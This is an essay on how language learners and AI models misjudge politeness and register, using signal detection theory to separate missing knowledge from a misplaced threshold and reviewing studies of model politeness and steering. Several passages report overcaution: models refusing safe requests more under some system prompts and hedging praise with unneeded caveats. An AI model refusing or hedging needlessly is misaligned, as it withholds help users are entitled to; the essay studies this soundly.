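Juliane House taught advanced German learners of English for 14 weeks. All of them heard and practised many everyday conversational phrases, and some also received explanations of how to make requests. In role plays and real conversations at the end, both groups had improved, and the students who had received explanations used a wider range of expressions. But the explanations did little to help students respond to other people's requests, where a speaker can't prepare a phrase in advance, and both groups remained poor at this.

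In an experiment with 18 students, Billmyer gave a group of Japanese students in the United States six hours of lessons on compliments. The students who took the lessons gave compliments more often and more spontaneously than those who didn't, and used a better range of adjectives, but their compliments were not significantly more appropriate. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

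Explanation seems most useful where experience gives few clues. Lawrence Bouton found that all learners got better at interpreting easy indirect answers, such as "Is it raining?" in reply to an invitation to go for a walk, whether or not their lessons covered the subject. Students improved much more at interpreting ironic praise, or "Does the sun come up in the east?" used to mean "obviously", if a teacher had explained how such answers work. Explanation may also have wider effects. Yoshimi taught students of Japanese about small words that storytellers use to keep listeners involved, and noticed that the students seemed to pay more attention to their listeners in ways the lessons had not covered. Kasper leaves this for future studies to check.

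### Why people rarely correct manners

Thomas warned that people may resent having their social judgement corrected. In Matsuda's example, telling a student that one doesn't ask such questions at a party implies that the student has behaved badly. Native speakers tend to tolerate unsuitable remarks less than grammatical errors, so learners most need correction where people are most reluctant to give it.

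Wyner and Cohen give the example of a student in Japan who tells a professor that a lecture was good. The student may seem to be claiming the right to judge it. The professor might be annoyed or amused, or might dismiss the remark as what one expects from a foreigner. All three reactions can look like polite thanks, so the student learns nothing. If people later become cooler towards the student, the change comes too late and is too vague for the student to trace it to one remark.

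Teachers, unlike strangers, have a duty to comment, but they also have reasons to be careful. *Raising second language learners' awareness about sociopragmatics* (1992), a case study of a language classroom, argues that teachers can correct some behaviour but should only discuss the rest, because a teacher who corrects everything may impose personal standards and threaten the learner's identity. It recommends comparing the norms of both cultures rather than measuring students against native speakers. Such a discussion can show learners how others will probably take a remark while leaving them free to make it.

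Teaching materials could supply what people are too polite to say, but many leave out the circumstances. Kitao found that Japanese students rated requests beginning "Will you…?" as much more polite than native speakers did, and used them more, probably because their English classes had taught them the form was polite. From a dialogue in which one unnamed person says "Will you open the window, please?" to another, students can learn the form and a label for it, but not who is speaking, how large a favour they can ask for this way, or what a more careful speaker would say. Wyner and Cohen imagine a learner who bumps into another shopper and says "I'm very sorry", as the textbook taught. The shopper is hurt and expects at least "I'm really sorry", which expresses more concern.

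Classroom talk can have the same effect. In role plays with German learners of English, Kasper found full-sentence answers, overly explicit requests and a lack of softening phrases, all of which she traced to the way people speak in lessons. She estimated that poor classroom input might contribute to about a third of the learners' pragmatic errors. When a teacher asks a question and comments on the answer, a complete sentence is a good reply because it shows that the student can form one, but it sounds stiff between friends. Practising with each other gives students more varied things to do. When Amy Ohta watched learners of Japanese practise polite requests in pairs, the stronger and weaker students helped each other make requests that neither could have managed alone.

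The table applies Bialystok's distinction between knowledge and control to each signal.

| Signal | What it has taught learners | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Set phrases, greetings and the existence of different terms of address, but little about when to soften (Matsuda; Kasper) | Mainly knowledge, and unevenly |
| Explanation | A wider range of expressions and the meaning of harder indirect answers, with no clear gain in judging when to pay a compliment (Matsuda) | Mainly knowledge |
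| Correction | The right negative answer in Indonesian, which learners then used in conversation (Kasper) | Both, in the one case described here |
| Practice | More fluent use of everyday phrases, though responding to other people's requests stayed difficult (Matsuda) | Mainly control |
| Social consequence | Which acts succeed with an adviser, but much less about how to word them (Bardovi-Harlig and Hartford) | Knowledge of acts, and probably control |

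## How can a lack of knowledge be told from poor calibration?

An assistant that consoles someone who only wanted a boiling point may have any of the three gaps, and one reply can't show which. A tester needs many situations where people who share the norms agree that consolation fits, and many where they agree that it doesn't. The tester then measures how often the model consoles in each set. Psychologists call the rate where consolation fits the hit rate (H) and the rate where it doesn't the false-alarm rate (F). They analyse these rates with signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception, such as how well listeners detect a tone.

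### Two rates, two numbers

The theory assumes that every situation supplies some amount of evidence, in this case evidence that the user needs consoling. The amounts overlap between situations where the user needs consoling and situations where the user doesn't. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a scowl, which may signal a threat or just concentration. A terse message to an assistant can be equally ambiguous. The model consoles whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. It can go wrong because the amounts of evidence overlap a great deal or because the threshold is in the wrong place.

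Suppose that the evidence follows a bell curve in each kind of situation and that both curves have the same spread. H and F are then enough to work out the overlap and the threshold. The calculation uses a function called z, which converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(.50) = 0. Ninety per cent lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so z(.90) = 1.28 and, by symmetry, z(.10) = −1.28. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

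d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the middles of the two curves. When d′ is zero, the model can't tell the situations apart. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the point halfway between the curves. A negative c means the model uses the register readily, and a positive c means it holds back.

Here are three invented models, each tested on equal numbers of the two kinds of situation.

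| Model | H | F | d′ | c | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | .90 | .60 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 65% |
| Reserved | .40 | .10 | 1.03 | +0.77 | 65% |
| Muddled | .55 | .45 | 0.25 | 0 | 55% |

For the eager model, z(.90) is 1.28 and z(.60) is 0.25. The difference is 1.03, and minus half the sum is −0.77. The eager and reserved models are equally good at distinguishing situations that call for consolation from those that don't, but they err in opposite directions. If either model's threshold were moved to the midpoint, it would console in about 70% of the situations that call for it and 30% of those that don't. The muddled model isn't biased toward or against consoling, but it can hardly tell the situations apart. Asking it to console less would reduce unneeded consolation but make it miss more situations that call for it.

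Accuracy alone can't distinguish the eager model from the reserved one, and real models can differ in the same way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a test of when to use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely used the tool, even where it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

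Telling a lack of knowledge from poor calibration matters because a remedy for one would fail with the other. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually the inspectors see as well as before, but their criterion for calling an item faulty has changed.

Sensitivity can also fall below zero. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether a human or an AI had written German texts. On short chat messages, the post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81, meaning that human messages moved it further towards answering "AI" than AI messages did. A misplaced threshold can't produce this result, because it affects both kinds of text alike. Most of the post-trained models treated features such as long words and nouns as signs of AI, though in these messages they were signs of human writing. Similarly,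 an assistant that took exclamation marks for distress would console cheerful users more than grieving ones. It would have a false belief, like the learner who thought "would like" was too polite for a friend.

### Where the threshold belongs

A criterion away from zero isn't necessarily a fault. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, explain that a criterion can only be best for some stated goal. If the goal is to make as many correct choices as possible, the best value is

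c* = ln(share of situations where the register doesn't fit ÷ share where it fits) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. When the two kinds are equally common, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the threshold belongs at the midpoint. The eager model's −0.77 would be right for a service where about 69% of conversations call for consolation, such as a bereavement helpline.

If only one conversation in ten calls for consolation, a model with moderate knowledge (a d′ of 1.03) makes the fewest errors by hardly ever consoling anyone. Its best criterion is ln(9) ÷ 1.03, or about 2.14, and at that threshold it would console only about 5% of the people who need it.

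Few developers would want that, because leaving a distressed person unconsoled is worse than consoling someone who doesn't need it. They can account for this difference by multiplying the ratio inside the logarithm by the harm of a needless consolation divided by the harm of a missing one. The best criterion returns to zero if a missing consolation is nine times as bad as a needless one, and is about 1.07 if it is only three times as bad.

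A criterion that suits training can therefore be wrong in use. Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations, half of which involve distress, and treats both errors as equally bad. The model learns a criterion of zero, which is right for that data. After release, only 100 in every 1,000 conversations call for consolation. The model consoles the user in about 70 of those conversations and in about 273 of the other 900. About four in five of its consolations are now misplaced, although the model has not changed since training.

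Rewards can have the same effect. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes how, in signal detection theory, a larger reward for one response shifts a monkey's criterion in favour of that response. If raters score warmth highly in sad conversations and barely mark it down elsewhere, they could similarly shift a model's criterion in favour of warmth.

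A developer who tells a model how common each situation is would still have to check where the model's threshold ends up. Laubrock tested something similar by telling models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Someone who fully trusted these figures would change their log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a text is by an AI) by 2.77 between the two statements. The six base models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. After post-training, five of the six shifted too far, by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount in total, though the size of the shift depended on the wording.

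In machine learning, "calibration" usually has another meaning, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated in this sense if it is right 80% of the time when it reports being 80% sure. Such a model can still have a calibration gap. If the eager and reserved models both reported 65% confidence in every choice, both would be perfectly calibrated in the machine learning sense, even though one consoled too much and the other too little. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) likewise found that real models answering questions could differ in sensitivity and bias yet look alike on the usual measures of confidence.

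### When the numbers mislead

The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same spread, which can't be checked from a single pair of H and F values. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found unequal spreads in every model it examined. When the spreads differ, a model that has only become more cautious can seem to have learned something. Suppose the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 where consolation doesn't fit and 1.67 where it does, with the middles 1.5 apart. A model with a low threshold might have H = .82 and F = .50, which gives a d′ of 0.9. If only the threshold rises, the rates might fall to .50 and .07, which gives a d′ of 1.5. To avoid this error, testers can measure H and F at several thresholds, or use the model's probabilities for each answer instead of only its choices.

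Combining results from different prompts causes the opposite error. Suppose one model behaves like the eager model under one prompt and like the reserved model under another, with a d′ of 1.03 each time. If a tester pools the answers, H is .65 and F is .35, which gives a d′ of only 0.77 and a criterion of zero. The tester would underestimate what the model knows and miss its leaning under each prompt. This can easily happen because small changes of wording can move the criterion a long way. When Laubrock changed the order of the two possible answers, the share of chat messages that the base model OLMo 2 called AI fell from 89% to 0%.

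Rates of 0 and 1 are also a problem, because z is infinite there. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of uses and 1 to each count of situations. This makes the calculation possible, but if a model never consoles anyone, the tester still has very little evidence of what it can distinguish.

A more basic difficulty is that H and F count only what appears in the reply. If a model chooses the plain register but can't keep consoling phrases out of it, each of those phrases counts as a false alarm. Trouble producing the chosen register can then look like a low threshold or, if the model adds and omits such phrases haphazardly, like poor sensitivity. Other tests have to rule this out.

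### Four further tests

The quickest test is to check whether the errors lean one way, but this shows only the direction of a model's bias, not whether it can discriminate. Errors that are nearly all too warm can suggest poor calibration, but a model with H = .90 and F = .88 also errs almost entirely on the warm side, and its d′ is about 0.1. It consoles nearly everybody because it can't tell who needs it, or at least doesn't show that it can. A developer has to compare H and F to find out whether a model discriminates.

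A tester can also ask the model to judge whether a given reply suits a situation, then have it write its own reply to the same situation in a separate conversation. If the model recognises that consolation is out of place but consoles anyway, it probably doesn't lack the knowledge, though this alone doesn't separate a calibration gap from a production gap.

Poor judgement is harder to interpret. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, ran paired tests of this kind on 14 models, using three tasks about meaning and logic rather than register. In one task, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word (such as "the" or "a") every time but were less accurate when judging sentences that contained the choice. A tester who saw only their judgements would have underrated them. In a logic task, Claude scored 5% as a judge, mainly because it ignored the required answer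 format.

The wording of the question can also affect a model's answer. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise and, in other versions, whether it was a mistake. For four of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". A tester should therefore ask both whether a reply suits the situation and whether it is out of place.

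Even a model that fails every such question may contain the relevant information. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity, and these separated human from AI texts well where the models' own answers didn't. But classifiers that only counted words did as well or better, so the probes show only that the information was available, not that a model understands what it means. A tester who reports a "lack of knowledge" should say whether the information was missing or was present but not used in the answer.

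A tester can also name the register in the prompt or add a factual cue. If the prompt includes "Answer plainly, without reassurance" and the unwanted consolation disappears, the model can write in the plain register, but the tester hasn't learned whether it would have known to choose it. A factual cue, such as "The user is a chemistry teacher checking a worksheet", leaves that choice to the model, so success is better evidence that it knows when the register fits. A general reminder to match the tone to the occasion supplies neither the register nor any facts.

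Any of these cues may only move the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) varied the standing instructions given to 13 models and measured how often they refused safe and unsafe requests. All 13 refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing unsafe requests than when told to prioritise answering. Sensitivity changed less consistently, rising in some models and falling in others. The threshold, c, differed by 0.25 on average between these two kinds of instruction, while the largest reported difference in sensitivity, d′, was 0.21, so the best evidence for the paper's conclusion is the consistency across models. Clearer instructions also produced more refusals without reliably improving discrimination. Refusing isn't a register, but a tester who adds a cue should still measure both H and F again, because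 a cue that reduces needless consolation may also reduce consolation that is needed.

Examples give the model more information than a reminder does. Sensitivity to authorship rose reliably in eight of Laubrock's 11 tests on chat messages when 16 correctly labelled texts came before each question. Laubrock takes this to mean that part of the problem was a wrong idea of which features indicate an AI, and that examples can correct it.

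Finally, the tester can ask the model directly for a register and have people rate the result without knowing whether a model wrote it. The samples might include a condolence letter, a legal notice and a plain factual answer. Poor ratings suggest that the model has trouble producing the register, and so do consoling phrases that remain in a reply after the user has asked for a plain one. Good ratings show that the model can write in the register when that is its only task, but not that it would use the register unprompted or keep it up through a long conversation about something else.

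Researchers can also move the threshold directly. Dong and colleagues did this by adding a fixed pattern to models' internal activity, then trained four models to behave the same way without it. The threshold moved towards acting, and no model's sensitivity changed significantly. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act, and mostly fell or barely changed in those that had been too ready. When the researchers instead trained the models on correct answers, sensitivity rose and the threshold also moved, so an improvement after ordinary training doesn't show which fault a model had before.

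### Observed and expected formality

Counting uses of a register works for consolation, which is either there or not. Formality comes in degrees. Patreucha (2026), in *Formal Adequacy Index (based on Polish-language material)*, proposes to estimate how formal a text is from its wording, estimate separately how formal it should be from the situation, and subtract:

D = observed formality − expected formality

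D is positive when the text is too formal and negative when it is too casual. The text counts as adequate if D stays between a lower and an upper limit. These limits can be at different distances from zero, because a slightly stiff note to a friend may matter more or less than a slightly casual one to a dean.

Patreucha tried the index on 420 Polish emails apologising for lateness, some written by people and some by a language model. Patreucha based expected formality on five facts about the recipient: role, age, closeness to the sender, education and attitude to politeness. Observed formality combined readability, the number of politeness markers and length. The limits allowed a deficit of 2 and an excess of 1 when expected formality was low, and a deficit of 1 and an excess of 2 when it was high.

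Only 108 emails, about 26%, counted as adequate. Where low formality was expected, the model's emails passed less often than people's did. This fits the complaint that assistants are stiff, but the evidence is weak. Patreucha chose the weights and limits by judgement and had not checked the results against readers' opinions. The two scales also use different units, so subtracting one from the other may not mean much. About three-quarters of these ordinary apologies failed, which is at least as much reason to doubt the measure as to doubt the emails. The measure also counts length as formality, so a long, rambling apology to a friend scores as more formal than a short one.

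With better scales, the index could help to separate the gaps. Suppose three situations call for formality of −2, 0 and +2. A model that writes at −1, 1 and 3 is always one step too formal, but it adjusts correctly from one situation to the next, which suggests a calibration gap. A model that writes at 1 every time is also one step too formal on average, but its formality doesn't change with the situation. That could be a knowledge gap, or a production gap if the model can write in only one manner. The average of D is the same for both models, so a tester also has to check whether observed formality rises with expected formality.

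### How far the comparison with learners goes

Both language learners and models can make an unsuitable remark either because they don't know the right register or because they misjudge when to use it. Methods for telling these apart in learners can also be used on models. Bardovi-Harlig and Dörnyei used videos to test judgement separately from production, and asking a learner directly for a polite request is much like asking a model for a named register.

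Learners and models make these errors for different reasons. Many learners carry over rules from a first language, such as when to thank someone with a blessing. A model has no equivalent first language, since it learns most of its registers together from a mixture of texts. Habits from fine-tuning may interfere in a similar way, but the model acquires them after the rest of its knowledge, not before it.

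Identity is another difference between people and models. Matsumura's students knew the Canadian norm, chose not to follow it, and could explain why in an interview. A model can also give a reason when asked, but Laubrock's results give reason to doubt that its answers reliably describe what goes on inside it. The developer may also be the one who chose to depart from a norm. If a company instructs its assistant to be cheerful at all times, unsuitable cheerfulness is a result of that policy, and tests of the model's knowledge won't explain it.

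Time pressure, which is important in Bialystok's account of control, has no close counterpart in language models. Models don't rush their answers out of nerves, as people might in an exam, and many can work through a draft before they answer. Sieker and Zarrieß note that people produce language under limits of planning and memory, but they don't claim that similar mechanisms explain the mismatches in models. A model does have to build its reply one token at a time, so a poor opening can affect the rest, but this is a different constraint from pressure to speak quickly.

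Learners also get feedback, however vague, from the person they are talking to. An assistant may adjust within a conversation if the user complains, but its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Any lasting change comes from later training, often based on feedback from raters who were not the people being consoled.

Models are much easier to study than learners in one respect. A tester can give a model the same request a thousand times, changing only who is asking and starting afresh each time, whereas a learner would remember the earlier attempts and soon guess the purpose of the experiment.

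## Can models judge what suits a situation, and do they then write it?

When a prompt names the situation, language models can predict very well what people will consider appropriate. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this by pairing each of 37 everyday behaviours, such as laughing, flirting, cursing and reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church. This gave 555 items. There were also 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 items from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each item received about 40 ratings.

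The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every item, and its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average. Each of the 555 participants gave ratings that were further from the group's averages than the model's estimates were. A few months later, the researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came closer than 98.0% to 99.5% of participants, depending on the model. Participants could give only whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded the models' estimates in the same way, the range was 96.0% to 98.7%.

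GPT-5, the newer model, was a little better than GPT-4.5 at telling which items people find more appropriate than others, but a little worse at putting them at the right point on the scale. Its estimates explained 91% of the variation in the human averages, against 89% for GPT-4.5, but they were further off on average, by 0.81 points. A much larger error in placing items on the scale would be a calibration gap.

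The models also made some of the same mistakes. All four rated mumbling at the movies two to three points too low, and kissing there 1.5 to three points too high. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people tolerate mumbling because it is the least disturbing way to talk during a film, whereas the models went by the word's usual bad associations. Three of the four rated reading in church too low, two of them by more than 3.5 points, perhaps because the participants were thinking of hymn books. Both explanations are guesses. The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60, so a tester who uses one model to check another's judgement will miss some of the mistakes the two share.

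Beating every participant is less impressive than it sounds, because the models had to predict an average while the participants gave their own opinions. If ratings of flirting on a bus average 4, a participant who dislikes flirting and answers 1 is three points off, even if she knows that most people would mind it less. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think their society considers appropriate, not a private preference. But they accept that future research could compare models and people more directly by asking people to predict the average too.

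The items also covered behaviours rather than registers. Some involved speech, such as cursing, shouting and talking on the phone, but none were about wording. Someone can know that laughing at a job interview is risky and still greet the interviewer with "Hey". And every item specified the situation, which a user's message seldom does. An assistant has to infer whether a terse question about boiling water comes from a calm cook or a student in tears.

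### Polite words, rude meanings

Wording can be harder to judge than behaviour, because polite words don't always make a remark polite. For *T-FIX* (2025), experts checked a model's explanations of why utterances were polite. They generally agreed with it about "thank you" and "please". But the model often gave too much weight to "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which did not always express politeness, and it mistook an institutional "we" for a sign of solidarity. Similarly, *Assessing the Pragmatic Competence of an LLM Regarding Novel Discourse Markers* found that Gemini 3 Pro was good at explaining what new discourse markers (small words that do the work of "well" or "anyway") contribute to online messages, but sometimes missed the tone of the text or the writer's reason for using them.

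Mock politeness is polite wording with an impolite meaning. In an example from *The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026), a man arrives late at a barbecue restaurant, and a friend remarks that the presence of such a busy man is a great honour for the place. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 and five Chinese models to sort 100 Chinese dialogues into polite, impolite and mock polite. The models got 72% to 86% right with no further help, and 83% to 88% when the prompt included definitions and an example of each category. One of the models, Kimi K2, recognised open rudeness reliably but often mistook mock politeness for sincere politeness. It made this mistake less often when the prompt contained definitions. This suggests that it could detect the mismatch between wording and meaning, but that without definitions it either didn't check for it or lacked the researchers' criteria for mock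 politeness.

The test has only 100 dialogues, so most of the differences between the models are too small to rank them. The answer key is also open to question, as it was in the scene where Anna visits her teacher. Zhang and colleagues classify an interview as mock polite when a host asks an actor whether he would play an ugly character and the actor laughs and says "Sure, sure." Many readers would find nothing insulting in his answer.

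Models may also detect an insult without labelling it as one. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* cites a 2024 finding by Strachan and colleagues that AI did poorly at recognising unintended insults. They called this "hyperconservative" because the model avoided firm claims about what a speaker meant even when there were cues. In signal detection terms, the model has a high criterion for reporting an insult, which does not necessarily mean it has low sensitivity to insults.

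The article's own experiment tested writing. ChatGPT was given five filmed arguments over parking spaces, one turn at a time, and asked to respond to each turn. As the hostility continued, it increasingly answered rudeness with rudeness, but it often implied an insult instead of stating one. People are mostly more direct. In an earlier study of disputes involving religious hatred, which the article cites, 89.3% of the impolite utterances used conventional insults and other stock forms of rudeness. ChatGPT evidently detected how heated the exchange had become, but it then wrote in a manner that few people would choose in a car park. Its training against abusive language is the likely reason, though five arguments are a small sample.

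Honorifics, the forms that mark respect in languages such as Korean, allow a stricter test, because a verb ending either belongs to the required level or doesn't. According to the same article, Lee and Wang found in 2023 that most models failed to capture when to use Korean honorifics. *LoCar* (2026), which evaluates in-car assistants, used models as judges and found that they still had trouble telling apart two polite levels, *haeyo* and the more formal *hapsyo*. Their agreement with human judges rose from 0.69 to 0.94 when the researchers added a simple program that checks only the endings. Since the program doesn't assess the social situation, the models' difficulty must have been mostly with recognising the forms, not with deciding which one suits the occasion.

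*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that models reproduce the surface markers of politeness but don't reliably apply its norms across cultures. The survey cites studies from 2023 and 2024 for this, so it may underrate current models.

### Judging an answer and writing one

Sieker and Zarrieß found in paired tests of 14 models that good judgement doesn't guarantee good writing. The evidence from their three tasks varies in quality.

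One task used questions that rest on a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" Three models were tested on whether they challenged the assumption when writing a reply, and whether they could tell if a given reply had accepted it. On one set of German political questions, GPT-4o challenged the assumption in 38% of cases but judged 63% of replies correctly, while Mistral-7B scored 10% and 38%. On another set, GPT-4o was slightly better at writing (84%) than at judging (78%). The judging prompt stated the false assumption explicitly, whereas the writing prompt left the model to spot it, which may explain some of the gap.

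In the logic task, the model either supplied a missing colour that made a conclusion follow from some statements, or judged whether a finished conclusion followed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3% as a writer and 51% as a judge, but guessing "true" or "false" at random would also score about 50% as a judge. Ten of the 14 models scored between 41% and 56% as judges, so most of them showed no ability to judge that could have helped them write.

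The third task allows a fairer comparison because the model chose between two options in both roles. It tested the German equivalents of words such as "the" and "a". "A sun" sounds odd because there is only one, so people say "the sun". As a writer, the model filled a gap with one of two words, and as a judge, it decided whether a completed sentence was appropriate. The table covers the nine models that gave a usable answer at least 93% of the time in both roles.

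| Model | Correct as judge | Correct as writer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 60% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 100% | 78% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 97% | 78% |
| Phi-4 | 92% | 75% |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |

The top five models in the table are open models, which anyone can download, and all of them judged better than they wrote. Some other open models had wider gaps but also gave more unusable answers. Two small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, judged worse than they wrote and were no better than chance at either.

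Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o was 25 points better at judging than at writing, GPT-4.1 was about equally good at both, and GPT-5 was 14 points worse at judging. The newer models made far fewer writing mistakes, which narrowed the gap in this task. The gap reversed in GPT-5 partly because it judged worse than GPT-4.1.

When the correct word was "the", most models noticed a wrong "a" in a finished sentence but often wrote "a" themselves. When the correct word was "a", this gap between judging and writing largely disappeared, because the models tended to write "a" anyway. Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that the gap is clearest where the right answer conflicts with what a model writes by default. This may also explain why GPT-4o wrote the right word for only 64% of the items it judged correctly, but for all of the few it misjudged. We would expect this pattern if items that require "a" are easy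 to write but slightly harder to judge.

Applying these results to register is an inference. If a model usually writes warm, careful replies, writing a blunt one would be like writing "the" for a model that prefers "a". The model might recognise that bluntness fits and still not produce it. The comparison is plausible because both tasks require the model to override a habit. But choosing between "a" and "the" involves a single word with one right answer, while a register runs through a whole text, and readers may disagree about whether it fits. A model that overrides its habit for one word could still return to it over several paragraphs.

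### Feedback that hedges too much

Giving feedback on someone's work is closer to choosing a register, since the wording has to suit both the speaker's opinion and the speaker's goal. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) uses short scenarios from earlier research with people. In one, Bob has given a presentation and asks John, who knows a lot about presentations, how it was. The prompt gives John's real opinion, on a scale from zero to three hearts, and his goal, which is to be accurate, to make Bob feel good, or both. In another condition, the prompt gives no goal.

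Eleven models chose among eight answers, from "It was terrible" to "It wasn't amazing". GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, and those of the large Llama models at around 0.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 0.41, and the smallest Llama models' choices hardly resembled people's. When John wanted to be both kind and accurate about a bad performance, Llama 3.3 70B, the open model closest to the human pattern, chose "It wasn't terrible", as people do. But when he wanted only to be accurate, people often said "It was bad", while models sometimes still softened the answer.

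Zhao and Hawkins then had 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) write their own answers. Another 156 people compared the answers and preferred the model's to the human's in 66% of trials. This share was highest (72%) when the goal was to be accurate and lowest (about 58%) when the prompt stated no goal.

The evaluators also compared pairs of answers from the same source, one written for the goal in the scenario and one for a different goal. They picked the fitting answer 66% of the time when people had written the pair and 75% of the time when a model had. When the answers differed in the number of hearts rather than the goal, the figures were 71% and 76%. The models therefore adjusted their wording to the situation at least as well as people did, provided the prompt stated John's opinion and goal.

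The models also differed from people in how they were polite. Politeness theory distinguishes positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments and interest, from negative politeness, which avoids imposing through hedges and indirectness. People and models both used more positive politeness as the number of hearts rose. But people also hedged less when they liked the work, while the models went on hedging. After an excellent presentation, a person might say, "I loved it, Bob!", while a model might call it excellent overall and add that Bob could perhaps consider slowing down a little. This looks like a calibration gap, because the models' wording changes with the situation but is too cautious when the news is good.

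It is less clear whether this departure from a statistical norm is a fault, because the people who compared the answers mostly preferred the models'. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners will hear hedged praise as faint praise, but they didn't test this. They also found no significant difference in politeness strategies between the answers that evaluators preferred and those they rejected. They suspect that some evaluators ignored the hearts and the goal and picked whatever sounded nicer. The evaluators were also bystanders reading single comments, and Bob might feel differently if every compliment he received were hedged.

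The three models that wrote answers date from 2024, so the study can't show whether newer ones hedge as much. OpenAI was still promising fewer unnecessary caveats in March 2026, which suggests that the habit had persisted through several generations of its models. Patreucha found that an unnamed model did worse than people where little formality was expected. Given the doubts about his index, this only weakly supports the idea that models are worst at casual writing.

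The same answers also show how much a judge depends on context. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used a model to classify the politeness strategies in 135 of Zhao and Hawkins's comments. The model identified all 31 blunt comments but only one of the 14 that criticised through a hint. It agreed with the researchers' labels 91% of the time on 43 sentences from their own material, where the labels didn't depend on a hidden opinion. The people who labelled Zhao and Hawkins's comments had known what the speaker really thought, but the model saw only the words. "It was interesting" is plainly criticism if you know the speaker gave the recital zero hearts. An assistant often has only its users' words too, and it can't work out what they have left out from knowledge of politeness alone.

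### A control for informality inside a model

Researchers can also look for register in a model's internal activity, and then change that activity to see whether the writing changes. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) did this with Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. They collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian that used the same word literally and as slang, such as "there was a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire". The model therefore could not recognise slang from the word alone.

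They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into a large number of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. This one had 131,072 features. For each feature, the researchers calculated

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal),

which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate of a detector that reports slang whenever the feature is active. No single feature was a good detector on its own. One of the best was active for only 24% of the slang, although 97% of its activity was on slang.

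The researchers listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language. At the deeper of the two layers they studied, ten features appeared on all three lists. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the three lists shared fewer than one feature on average and never more than seven. Most of the features linked to slang belonged to one or two languages, but Gemma evidently has a small set that responds to slang in all three.

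To test whether these features affect writing, the researchers averaged the directions of the ten shared features into a single vector v and added it to the model's activity h at every word or piece of a word it wrote:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the text more casual and a negative α more formal. The model completed 20 sentence openings in nine languages, six of which had not been used to find the features, and GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of the completions from 0 to 1. In those six languages, which included Japanese, Thai and Amharic, the average fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most casual. Adding random features did not have this effect. Given the opening "Yo, that party was…", the model continued "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" at a formal setting and "LIT last night!" at a casual one.

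Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the vector they added may carry enthusiasm as well as informality, since slang like "sick" for "excellent" differs from the literal word in mood as well as register. GPT-4o-mini's ratings also correlated only moderately with people's (0.62), and people checked only four of the languages. About one completion in ten switched language, usually to English. The study covers only one fairly small model from 2024.

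Even so, the experiment makes a simple production gap unlikely for this model, because Gemma could write both casually and formally when the researchers steered it. But it doesn't show that Gemma uses the right register for the situation without steering. The same α pushes every reply in the same direction, whether the user is planning a party or a funeral, so this kind of steering moves only the criterion.

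*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) illustrates the risk. It used a similar method to make a model's replies more empathetic and politely friendly. The effect on friendly politeness was about 20 times larger in conversations of several turns than in single replies, so a test on single replies alone would have shown very little of it. But the steered model sometimes repeated itself word for word, wrote things that didn't fit the context, or inflated the register beyond what the conversation called for.

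## What does a full test on Persian ritual politeness show?

Few studies provide much of what a tester needs to tell the three gaps apart. The most complete is about taarof, a system of ritual politeness that Iranians use every day.

### An offer from a taxi driver

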